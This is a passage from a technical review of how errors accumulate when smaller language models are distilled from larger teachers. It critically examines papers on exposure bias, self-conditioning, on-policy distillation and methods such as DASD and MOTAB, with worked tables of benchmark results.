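$$R(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim d_S}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_S\big)\Big]$$

(This R has nothing to do with the reward range R of the previous section.) If the student did equally well after both kinds of text, R(l) would equal l times ε(l). The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the regret exceeds that figure:

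$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)}\times 100\%$$

Suppose a student's divergence on its teacher's prefixes is 0.02 per token throughout. On its own prefixes, the divergence is 0.02 for the first 100 tokens, 0.03 for tokens 101 to 500, and 0.04 for tokens 501 to 1,000.

| Length l | l × ε(l) | R(l) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 500 | 10 | 14 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 34 | 70% |

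Suppose another student has a divergence of 0.05 per token after both kinds of prefix. Its excess error is 0% at every length, but its regret reaches 50 by 1,000 tokens, well above 34. Excess error isolates the effect of a student reading its own text, so it isn't enough on its own to rank students.

The regret doesn't count wrong answers either. A student that often splits 17 × 24 in a way its teacher rarely uses adds to its regret but can still reach 408. Conversely, if a student gets stuck repeating a line, a teacher that reads this text may also predict another repetition. The two models then agree closely on useless text, and the regret hardly grows.

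Arora and colleagues tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. In place of a true teacher they used a copy of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on such text. The model continued 20,000 passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512. The result depended heavily on how the software chose tokens:

| Choice of tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
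|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 81% |

All three rows used the same model parameters, so training can't explain their differences. Picking only very probable tokens produces loops, which are prefixes quite unlike a Wikipedia article. Reasoning models normally sample, so the 39% is the relevant figure for them.

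Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as growing "near-quadratically" with length. The curve may well bend upwards, but it is far below the quadratic worst case. An excess of 70% means that the regret is 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, while the quadratic bound at 500 tokens allows it to be 500 times as large. The paper also treats l × ε(l) as a lower bound on the regret, but the regret can be lower if a student is closer to its teacher on its own text than on the teacher's.

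### The effect of the training loss

Two distillation papers from February 2026 used the metric to compare ways of training a student. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) distilled GPT-2 and Llama models into smaller ones, with sequences of at most 512 tokens. Standard distillation compares the two models' final next-token probabilities. DistillLens also compares their middle layers, whose outputs can be converted into token probabilities with the same matrix that the model uses after its last layer. An extra loss pulls the student's intermediate probabilities towards the teacher's, penalising both overestimates and underestimates.

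Dhakal and colleagues found lower excess error with this loss than with standard distillation, although every training prefix came from fixed data. A better loss can therefore reduce the mismatch without training on student-written prefixes. This is consistent with the theoretical point that a low enough teacher-forced loss controls free-running behaviour.

The students' answers also improved. The smallest GPT-2 student averaged 21.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, compared with 17.2 after standard distillation. MiniLLM, an on-policy method, scored 21.3. But a student that resembles its teacher more closely in every layer may be better for many reasons, and overlap with a reference is a poor measure of whether a chain of reasoning is correct.

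Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, distilled models that answer questions about images. They set aside 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens and plotted two running totals of the divergence between teacher and student. One used prefixes from the dataset, as in training, and the other used prefixes the student had generated, as in testing. The gap between the two totals widened with length.

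Excess error rose quickly for both SFT and standard distillation, then levelled off at around 30%. A constant percentage means total error still grows in proportion to length, but about 30% faster than it would on familiar prefixes. The two-state recovery model predicts this kind of pattern once the share of off-track responses has settled. However, the responses were only a little over 100 tokens long, which is too short to show whether the plateau would last for thousands of tokens.

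To reduce the excess error, they train the student on a small amount of its own text. At each position in a training response, they sample four tokens from the student and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for the token after each one. The excess error then stayed between −10% and 10%, and was negative early in the response. The student's average score on six benchmarks also rose from 64.3 to 66.4.

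The better scores more likely came from the extra information the student received from the teacher, which supplied probabilities after tokens that the dataset didn't contain. The smaller mismatch is a less likely reason because the largest gain, 5.1 points, came on MMBench, a multiple-choice test where answers usually leave little room for errors to build up.

### Planting errors in a running sum

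Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured wrong answers directly. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its value, added it to the running total and reported the new total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, and no turn was intrinsically harder than another.

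They scored each turn relative to the model's previous answer. If the total should be 40 but the model's last answer was 43, and the next word is worth 12, then 55 counts as correct. An old mistake doesn't by itself make later turns wrong, so a fall in turn accuracy has to come from new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues ran this test on open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which they told to answer without any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, contrary to the constant error rate in the simple (1 − e)^L argument.

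The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones in the same format and controlled what share were wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

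Larger models performed much better over many turns. Several with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But errors planted in the history still made them less accurate, so scale alone didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

Reasoning seemed to prevent earlier errors from causing later ones. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also point out that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, they saw no references to earlier answers.

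This limits what the result shows about exposure mismatch. The planted errors were in earlier answers that the model could ignore, while a reasoning model that makes a slip at token 2,000 has to continue the same trace. The paper's test of Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step is a closer analogue, since the earlier reasoning remained in the conversation. Planted errors reduced accuracy in that test. But it is difficult to plant them convincingly, because a wrong answer after correct reasoning creates a contradiction, and wrong reasoning can fail at either the lookup or the addition.

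Prompting the models to check their work gave mixed results. In each turn, Sinha and colleagues asked them to verify the last total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. These checks are recovery attempts in the recovery model's terms. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking used up their context window and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

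Shortening the context to the most recent turns worked better. Gemma3-12B lasted longer, and the shorter the window, the better it did. However, a short window removes both length and old errors, so this test can't separate their effects. The method also works here because each new total requires just the previous one. A proof that uses a result from 5,000 tokens earlier would fail if the window had dropped that result.

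Self-conditioning looks like exposure mismatch but may have a different cause. Exposure mismatch comes from prefixes unlike those the model saw in training, but a prefix full of wrong sums may be familiar. Authors who make many mistakes usually make more, so a model trained to predict text should expect further errors. Sinha and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation. They compare self-conditioning with the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which larger models tend to be better at. This would explain why scale doesn't help.

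They also didn't compare the same model before and after SFT on external traces. Planted errors hurt the non-thinking models in every family they tested, even when the models output only numbers, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to models trained on a reasoning teacher's traces. Finding it in such a model isn't enough to show that the traces caused it.

Generating more text often helps a model. When the models had to add many values in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle more than six without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5, the best model tested, managed 2,176. For these models, the benefit of writing out the steps was much larger than any harm from reading their own output.

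### Editing a model's own answer

The made-up histories in the running-sum test may not resemble what a model would write. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) instead uses edited versions of each model's own answer. Its benchmark, SALT, has tasks with exactly one correct long output, so a program can mark every item in the model's answer.

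Across more than 50 models, before any editing, later items were much more often wrong when earlier ones were. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next was correct only about half the time. This correlation alone is weak evidence that errors cause more errors, because a weak model or a hard problem produces mistakes both early and late. The scoring also contributes to the correlation because it compares outputs position by position, so a model that skips one item can lose credit for all the items after it.

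The editing experiment avoids these problems. The model rewrites a string of DNA letters, swapping A with T and C with G. Each correct output letter depends on only one input letter, so editing earlier output doesn't change what the next letter should be. Amit and colleagues chose a position in the model's answer, either corrected some wrong letters before it or replaced some right ones with random wrong letters, and had the model write the letter at that position again. They compared the result with the same model's unedited answer for the same string at the same position, so neither length nor difficulty can explain a difference between the two. They collected about 51,000 results, including 4,910 unedited baselines.

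The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the probability that the next letter is correct. The adjusted rows separate the effect of the whole prefix from the effect of its last ten letters.

| Measured change in correctness | After corrections | After corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | +11.7 | −23.1 |
| Whole prefix, adjusted for the last ten letters | +8.3 | −21.4 |
| Last ten letters | +6.3 | −23.8 |
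| Last ten letters, adjusted for the whole prefix | +2.5 | −16.4 |

This is good evidence that errors in a model's own answer cause further errors. After adjustment, a given change in the share of correct letters had about twice as much effect across the whole prefix as in the last ten letters, so earlier errors also do harm. Corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since a model that is already nearly always right has little room to improve.

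The mechanism is less certain. A model copying a long string has to keep track of its place, and may do so by matching its latest output to the input. If so, random wrong letters would make it lose its place. This differs from becoming more error-prone in general, and it may not happen when a model writes a mathematical argument. Amit and colleagues also caution that their random edits differ from natural errors in type and location.

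They then estimated the effect of length while holding the correctness of the prefix constant. The probability of a correct letter fell by 43 points from the start to the longest answers, and 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters. Without the control for correctness, the drop was 50 points. Amit and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the prefix governs what follows and that length has only a limited further effect. But controlling for correctness removed only 7 points, so most of the decline along these answers was associated with length itself. Their conclusion is more convincing for later letters, where the effect of length had flattened out. Length was also the only factor they didn't manipulate, so its effect is only an association. And since the DNA answers averaged fewer than 100 letters, we can infer little from the plateau about traces of 10,000 tokens.

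Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Amit and colleagues found that, in the unedited data, reasoning models were no more resilient to earlier mistakes than ordinary ones. Both findings could be true, because SALT marks only the final answer, which a reasoning model writes after its reasoning. If the reasoning contains a misunderstanding, many items in the answer will be wrong together, even if no item influences the next. Settling the question would require editing the reasoning itself.

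### Length and difficulty

Many papers support claims about error accumulation with the simpler observation that longer responses are more often wrong. *Think or Not?* (2025), for example, introduces a measure of how far a response diverges from a reference solution, based on how little information the two share. On grade-school maths problems, the divergence rose with length, and wrong answers were slightly longer than right ones. The paper takes this as a sign that extra tokens often add noise.

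Models write more when a problem is hard. Suppose a student model answers 95% of easy problems correctly in about 1,000 tokens, and 40% of hard ones in about 10,000. A plot of accuracy against length would fall steeply, even if the student continued its own prefixes as accurately as its teacher's.

Comparing several responses to the same problem removes this confound, but mistakes may still cause longer responses rather than result from them, because a model that detects an error may generate further attempts. Length limits also distort the comparison. The usual tests of mixed SFT-RL methods give zero to a response that reaches 8,192 tokens without an answer, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point.

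*Think or Not?* also varies the length of reasoning directly, by stopping it once the model's probabilities over the possible answers are concentrated enough. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, this halved the number of tokens across six benchmarks and raised average accuracy by about 1%. Much of the later text was evidently unnecessary, but there is little sign that it seriously harmed accuracy.

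Position within a response, like total length, is confounded with difficulty. The first lines of a solution often restate the question and the decisive calculation comes later, so errors can become more frequent along a trace just because the steps get harder. The running sum and the DNA task avoid this by making every step equally difficult, but they look very little like mathematics.

A fair test of a distilled reasoning model would compare how the same student continues its own text and the teacher's text, on the same problem and from the same stopping point. Both prefixes would need to be equally correct, or the test couldn't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of wrong text. Experiments that cut off distilled students' own traces come closer to this.

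## Supervised data in which a teacher continues the student's own text

If a student model performs worse because its SFT data never includes its own prefixes, a simple remedy is to add some to the data. The student starts a solution, the teacher finishes it, and SFT continues on the combined text. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's token probabilities are unavailable or its vocabulary differs from the student's. Two Alibaba teams with overlapping membership tried this on long reasoning traces in 2026, and both began by measuring how far the student diverged from its teacher.

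### The cut-off test

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (DASD) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter student, on 50,000 mathematical traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The student then answered the training questions without the teacher's text, and each response was cut off at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's trace. The share of responses that reached this cap rose with the length of the teacher's trace.

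The team concluded that longer teacher prefixes make exposure bias worse. The test does show that the student behaves differently from its teacher when it writes alone, even on questions from its own training data. Chance variation in length can't explain why cut-offs are more common for longer traces, because a trace that happens to be unusually long gets a generous cap, which would make cut-offs rarer.

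But a response can hit the cap without any build-up of errors. Long traces mostly belong to hard problems, where a weaker model may need more attempts however well it handles its own text. Some of the responses may also have been endless loops. The DASD team knew about this problem and removed repetitive teacher traces because they can teach a student to repeat itself. A useful baseline would be to have the teacher answer each question twice and measure how often its second answer is more than 1.5 times as long as its first, but the team doesn't report one.

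Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, did include a baseline of this kind. They studied software agents, which fix a bug over dozens of turns of reading files, editing code and running tests. They used an embedding model to turn the history up to each turn into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between student and expert histories. After a brief dip, the distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30, then more slowly. The distance between different sets of the expert's runs stayed very low. The students had already learned from the expert's runs, so SFT hadn't prevented the drift. The measurement covers only ten problems, though, and a growing distance doesn't by itself mean worse decisions.

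### Letting the teacher finish

The DASD team turned the overlong responses into training data. In the final pipeline, the student answered 50,000 questions, and about 15,000 of its responses reached the length cap. The team cut each of these off at a random point in its second half, and the teacher wrote a new ending. Quality filters left 12,700 combined traces.

These choices mean that the teacher takes over very late. If the teacher's own trace had 8,000 tokens, the student writes between 6,000 and 12,000 before the teacher continues, which in most cases is more than the teacher needed for the whole solution. Such data can teach a student to finish a rambling answer, but it is less useful for teaching it to recover immediately after a mistake.

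A smaller trial used 7,700 combined traces and 20,000 additional teacher-written ones. In one version, the loss covered all tokens in the combined traces. In the other, the team masked the student's part, so the loss covered only the teacher's ending.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 50,000 teacher traces | 83.3 | 74.2 |
| Further training, student's part in the loss | 83.3 | 74.8 |
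| Further training, student's part masked | 80.8 | 72.3 |

The better version therefore gained nothing on one exam and 0.6 points on the other. Each score comes from 64 responses to each of 30 questions, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to about 1 point. There was no run with only the 20,000 additional teacher traces, which could account for the 0.6 points or could have made up for harm done by the combined traces.

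The final pipeline gives slightly better evidence. It adds the combined traces after two rounds of ordinary SFT, and the tests include programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 87.7 | 83.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| After training on combined traces | 88.5 | 83.3 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

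All five scores rose, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. If the changes were independent noise, all five would rise about 3% of the time, so a small real benefit is plausible. That benefit may not come from a smaller mismatch, because the last stage also gave the student extra practice on the questions where its answers had run too long. Fresh teacher solutions to the same questions might have helped as much. The team also reports more concise outputs, as expected after thousands of examples in which a teacher wraps up an overlong answer.

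Ordinary SFT improved this student far more. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 47.4 to 74.0 after SFT on traces that the teacher had sampled at temperature 0.6, which favours its most probable tokens, and to 83.0 after SFT on a larger set sampled at temperature 1.0. The teacher wrote every prefix in both sets. The mismatch may have done this student little harm by the end, or the more varied teacher text may have already reduced it. The mismatch may also have still been harmful, and the repair may not have worked well.

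### Masking and the student's own text

Masked tokens are excluded from the loss but stay in the prefix, so both versions of the DASD trial trained the student to continue its own text as the teacher would. A remedy for exposure mismatch should do exactly that. The masked version did only this with the combined traces, and it scored below the baseline on both exams. The DASD paper concludes that on-policy data is important, but the masked version should have helped too if unfamiliar prefixes had been the main problem.

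Any advantage the unmasked version had must come from the loss on the student's own tokens. The student already assigns these tokens high probability, so training on them changes the model little. This may limit the damage from another round of training on text the student did not generate. But the drops of 2.5 and 1.9 points are not far outside sampling noise, so this explanation rests on a weak result.

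For software agents, masking had the opposite effect. Lauffer and colleagues let a student begin each task and switched to an expert at a random turn among the first 30. They kept the runs that passed the tests and masked the student's turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this training raised their 32-billion-parameter student's success rate from 31.2% to 40.0%. Training without masking raised it only to 31.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter student on a different version of the benchmark, masking made no difference.

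The quality of the student's text may explain part of the contrast. Even in successful runs, the student sometimes kept reading files in small chunks or repeated one action, and computing a loss on those turns reinforces the habit. Filtering out the most repetitive runs raised the larger student's score by 3.6 points. However, DASD also trained on text from responses that had gone on too long, and the student's part did no visible harm there.

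Lauffer and colleagues have a better answer to the objection about added data. A model trained on 961 combined runs and 961 expert-only runs solved 23 more of the 500 problems than one trained on 2,000 expert-only runs. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also used software tasks and trained only on the teacher's actions. The version in which the student starts a run and the teacher completes it did better than SFT with both 4- and 8-billion-parameter students.

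The method thus has firmer support for agents than for mathematical reasoning. This is probably because an agent's mistake changes the files it works on and the outputs it reads afterwards, so its situation really does differ from the expert's. A student solving an equation may only have phrased a correct line differently.

### A teacher reading student text

When a teacher continues a student's text, the teacher has the mismatch, because it must work from prefixes that it would rarely write itself. Wang and colleagues call this "reversed exposure bias" and argue that it undermines on-policy distillation, in which the teacher evaluates every token of a student-written trace. They propose MOTAB ("Monitoring Trajectories and Backtracking when it strays") as a remedy.

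Their main evidence is a set of curves for two teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter student that had already gone through SFT. They compared a model's next-token probabilities after student-written text with its probabilities after teacher-written text. The KL divergence between the two distributions grew with the length of the text, whether the student or the teacher made the predictions.

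This comparison can't distinguish a mismatch from an ordinary difference in content. After 5,000 tokens, two solutions to the same problem will usually be at different points in the argument, so any model would predict different next tokens for them, even if the same author had written both. The excess-error measure of Arora and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same prefix. Comparing two separate teacher traces here would have shown how much of the rise differences in content alone would produce.

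A second set of curves shows that the student gives its own tokens a higher probability than the teacher does. The average gap in log probability, over tokens sampled from the student, is the reverse KL divergence, which is positive for any two models that differ. The gap therefore can't show that the teacher has stopped giving useful guidance.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a badly flawed prefix makes the teacher's prediction almost uniform, as if every continuation were equally likely. The prediction for a next step is a ratio:

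$$p_T(\text{step}\mid\text{prefix})=\frac{p_T(\text{prefix, step})}{p_T(\text{prefix})}$$

The proof incorrectly holds the denominator fixed as the numerator goes to zero. The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all possible steps, so the two shrink together and the distribution over next steps can stay just as concentrated. For example, a teacher that reads the incorrect "17 × 20 = 320" and then "17 × 4 =" will still predict 68 with confidence.

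*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence for the reversed mismatch. The researchers cut student solutions at various points, had a teacher finish them and checked the final answers on five sets of competition problems. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, continued text from an untuned base model of the same size. The other, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, continued text from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

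| Share of the student's solution supplied | Qwen3-4B, % correct | Distilled 7B model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| 25% | 32.8 | 40.3 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| 75% | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 36.5 |
| Student working alone | 12.5 | 29.6 |

The first teacher's lead over its student shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9. Zhang and colleagues caution that they had no control in which the teacher continued its own text, so the length of the prefix might explain the drop. A simple argument largely makes up for the missing control. If a model stops partway through a response and resumes from the same text, the result is still an ordinary response from that model, so its average accuracy doesn't change. This is exact for a cut at a fixed token position and approximate for a cut at a fixed share of the length. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to give the student a constant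 score, but it applies equally to the teacher, which would stay near 61% on its own half-finished solutions.

The student's text therefore hurts the teacher's performance, but possibly because it is wrong rather than unfamiliar. The experiment doesn't control for whether the prefix is correct. A student that succeeds 12.5% of the time will usually be heading for a wrong answer, and after 90% of its solution the teacher may have little left to write except the conclusion.

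Much of the harm was avoidable in either case. Zhang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-4B to finish student solutions. Its accuracy when continuing from 90% of a student's solution rose from 22.4% to 47.7%, although its accuracy from scratch fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. The original teacher evidently tended to go along with student text that it could have learned to recover from. This is a concern for DASD, whose teacher took over in the second half of answers that had already run too long.

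### Replacing single tokens

The teacher can correct the student's text during generation, which keeps it close to text the teacher would be likely to generate. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), the student proposes tokens. If a token is not among the teacher's 25 most probable, the teacher samples a replacement and the student continues from there. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities along the resulting text. The teacher replaces many tokens early in training and fewer as the student improves, so the share of student tokens grows without a prefix schedule.

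On grade-school maths problems, a student with 2 billion parameters reached 29.1% with this method, compared with 22.5% when it matched the teacher's probabilities on fixed solutions and 25.3% when it matched them on its own unfiltered text. Xu and colleagues also tried switching abruptly from fixed solutions to student text halfway through training. This did clearly worse than their method, and often worse than using either kind of text alone. The result favours a gradual shift, but the abrupt version also lacked the filter on bad tokens, which could explain the difference. The tasks had short answers, and the main trials used about 1,000 training examples.

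Wang and colleagues raise two objections to speculative distillation. They argue that constant correction keeps the student from encountering the consequences of its own mistakes, and that forced replacements produce disjointed text that is again unfamiliar to the teacher. The first objection has some merit, but it overstates how strict the original filter is. There are only ten digits, so the wrong 2 in "17 × 20 = 320" could well be among the teacher's top 25 tokens and pass. The second is plausible, but they don't measure it separately. They also present a theorem that any mixture of student and teacher text reduces one bias only by increasing the other, but the theorem relies on their mistaken lower bound of order L².

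The experiments compare MOTAB with a modified version of speculative distillation, which accepts a whole reasoning step only if the teacher's probability for it exceeds a set fraction of the student's. A win over this version doesn't show that MOTAB would beat the original.

### Backtracking to the last safe point

MOTAB lets the student write until a step looks bad to the teacher. A step ends at a full stop followed by a blank line. Its value V is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher gives to its tokens, which prevents long steps from scoring low just because they are long. The step is safe if V is at least

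$$\gamma=\gamma_0\,e^{-\alpha H}$$

where H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different continuations. The constants γ₀ and α set how strict the boundary is. When the teacher sees many reasonable ways to go on, H is high and the boundary drops, so the student has more freedom.

Once a step's value V falls below the boundary, the method locates the start of the error by picking the step with the largest fall in V from the step before, provided that the step before was safe. Suppose five steps have values of 0.80, 0.75, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and the boundary is 0.30 throughout. Step 5 is the first to fall below the boundary, but the largest fall is at step 3. The teacher therefore continues from the end of step 2, and steps 3 to 5 are left out of its input.

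The training trace consists of the student's steps 1 to 5, including the faulty ones, then the word "However", then the teacher's continuation from the end of step 2. Wang and colleagues call this stitching and use it to teach the student to abandon a bad line of reasoning and start again from an earlier point. The teacher can't explain what was wrong because it never received the faulty steps.

A correct step can also get a low value. In one of the two examples that Wang and colleagues print, the student is looking for the minimum of x² − 2x between −2 and an unknown a. The lowest point of the curve is at x = 1, and the student writes that it needs to determine whether 1 ≤ a. This step gets a value of 0.41, below the boundary of 0.48, even though it is correct and the teacher's replacement works through the two cases it implies. In the other example, the student correctly calculates that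 a ship has 33.75 women in first class and then rambles. In its correction, the teacher gets 33.75 again and states that no whole-number answer exists.

### What produced MOTAB's gains

According to the abstract, the average improvement is roughly 3%. The averages in the main results are hard to interpret because they combine ordinary accuracy with the share of problems the student solves at least once in four or eight attempts. The next table gives ordinary accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the student from the DASD work, with Qwen3-32B as its teacher.

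| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces (SFT) | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Student's own correct traces | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Modified speculative distillation, best of three settings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| MOTAB | 34.2 | 31.7 |
| MOTAB with a fixed boundary | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| MOTAB without backtracking | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| MOTAB without stitching | 32.1 | 29.6 |

With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, MOTAB's lead over speculative distillation was smaller. It scored 47.1 against 46.7 on AIME 2024, and 47.5 against 45.0 on AIME 2025. Each score comes from eight responses to each of 30 questions, so the standard error from sampling can be as high as 3 points for one score and about 4 for the difference between two. Every reduced version of MOTAB scored lower than the full version on both tests, but by less than the standard error of the difference. MOTAB's lead over SFT is much larger,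 at 12.9 and 7.5 points.

Added data is unlikely to explain the gain here, since the training set for these runs had 800 questions with five traces each. Learning to self-correct seems to account for a small part of it. Without stitching, the student never trains on a bad step followed by "However", and it scores about 2 points lower on each exam, but it still beats SFT by 10.8 and 5.4 points. That version still trains on a sound beginning written by the student and an ending written by the teacher.

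Such a trace could help because it trains the student on its own prefixes. It could also help because part of it is in the student's own style, so training does less damage to what the student could already do. The second explanation is worth considering because the DASD team measured 47.4% on AIME 2025 for this student before training, and with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, every method in the table ends up far below that. However, the two teams tested differently, and Wang and colleagues don't give a score for the untrained student. Training a model on its own correct traces would normally change it little, yet their student got only 21.7% after such training, so their test conditions may have been harsher.

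Results on other tasks also fit the idea that MOTAB damages the student less than SFT does. After training on mathematics alone, MOTAB students averaged 46.8 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 37.2 after SFT. Many of those instructions need only a short response, so errors have little room to build up.

The monitoring data don't point to a mismatch that grows with length either. Wang and colleagues found that V generally rose as a response went on, so the student's later steps fit the teacher better. Responses leave this sample when they cross the boundary, which biases it towards good ones, but the trend also appeared with the loosest boundary plotted. First crossings were spread evenly over the relative length of the responses, whereas a steadily growing mismatch should produce more of them towards the end.

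Wang and colleagues checked whether student and teacher agree better on the traces that MOTAB produces. With γ₀ at 0.5, the two models' token probabilities matched almost perfectly, but students did best on AIME 2025 with γ₀ at 0.3, where a gap remained. They attribute this result to the exploration that a looser boundary allows. The check covered the training data but not the trained student's behaviour. Neither team repeated its original measurement, the cut-off rate or the divergence curve, after training to see whether it had improved. Wang and colleagues also didn't try masking the student's steps, which would show whether the gain comes from having the student's text as context or from learning to imitate it.

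## Distillation experiments that compare student-written with teacher-written prefixes

SFT on combined traces changes several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the prefixes. On-policy distillation allows a more direct test. The student writes the trace and the teacher supplies only next-token probabilities, which researchers can also collect along teacher-written traces. If the two runs are otherwise identical, any gap in their results must come from who wrote the prefixes.

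### How on-policy distillation works

At each training step, the student samples a response to a question, as in RL. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. This takes only one pass over the text, because the teacher doesn't generate anything. The update makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one. The updated student then samples a new response for the next step.

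The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence along the student's own text:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

Each term, with its sign reversed, serves as the advantage of one token. Suppose the student slips in the multiplication example, writes 17 × 20 = 320, and continues to the answer 388. The advantages might look like this, if 68 and 388 count as single tokens:

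| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in "320" | 0.15 | 0.001 | −5.0 |
| 68 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| 388 | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |

The update makes the wrong digit much less likely and hardly changes the rest. RL would give the correct 68 the same advantage as the wrong 2. The final answer gets no penalty, because the teacher also assigns a high probability to 388 after 320. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows the same pattern in a real response to a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student's response treats the puzzle as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fall on the phrases that start the mistaken approach, and the wrong answer at the end gets none.

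The usual update in on-policy distillation corrects each token, as DAgger does, without accounting for that token's effect on later ones. Writing the 2 also leads the student to write worse text later, but the advantage of the 2 covers only that position. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that this makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient for the whole trace. However, its worst-case variance grows with the square of the response length, compared with the fourth power when the update also counts later tokens. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement.

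Agarwal and colleagues (2023) made the source of the text an adjustable setting in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. If D(y) is the divergence between teacher and student along a trace y, their loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{fixed data}}\,[D(y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\,[D(y)]$$

Each training step uses the student's own text with probability λ and a fixed dataset otherwise, so the student trains only on the dataset at λ = 0 and only on its own text at λ = 1. Because λ stays constant throughout a run, the mixture has no prefix schedule.

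### Cost compared with SFT and RL

Much of the recent interest in on-policy distillation comes from a comparison that the AI company Thinking Machines published in October 2025. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no post-training, on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B, and the resulting model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates, using roughly 77,000 prompts.

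The company extrapolated from the SFT run and estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation would take about a ninth of the additional compute that SFT needs if the teacher's traces already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher must first write them. For RL, the company relied on figures from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which had started both RL and on-policy distillation from a model that scored 55.0%. RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

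This is good evidence that the method is efficient, but weak evidence about exposure mismatch. RL and on-policy distillation both train on the student's own prefixes, so the prefixes can't explain the tenfold saving over RL. A more likely reason is that the teacher gives feedback on every token, while the answer checker gives it only on the whole response. In the comparison with SFT, the prefixes and KL direction differ, as usual, but so does the teacher. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT traces, while Qwen3-8B supplied the probabilities for on-policy distillation because, according to a footnote, it worked slightly better than the planned Qwen3-32B. Also, nobody ran SFT on the 2 million prompts.

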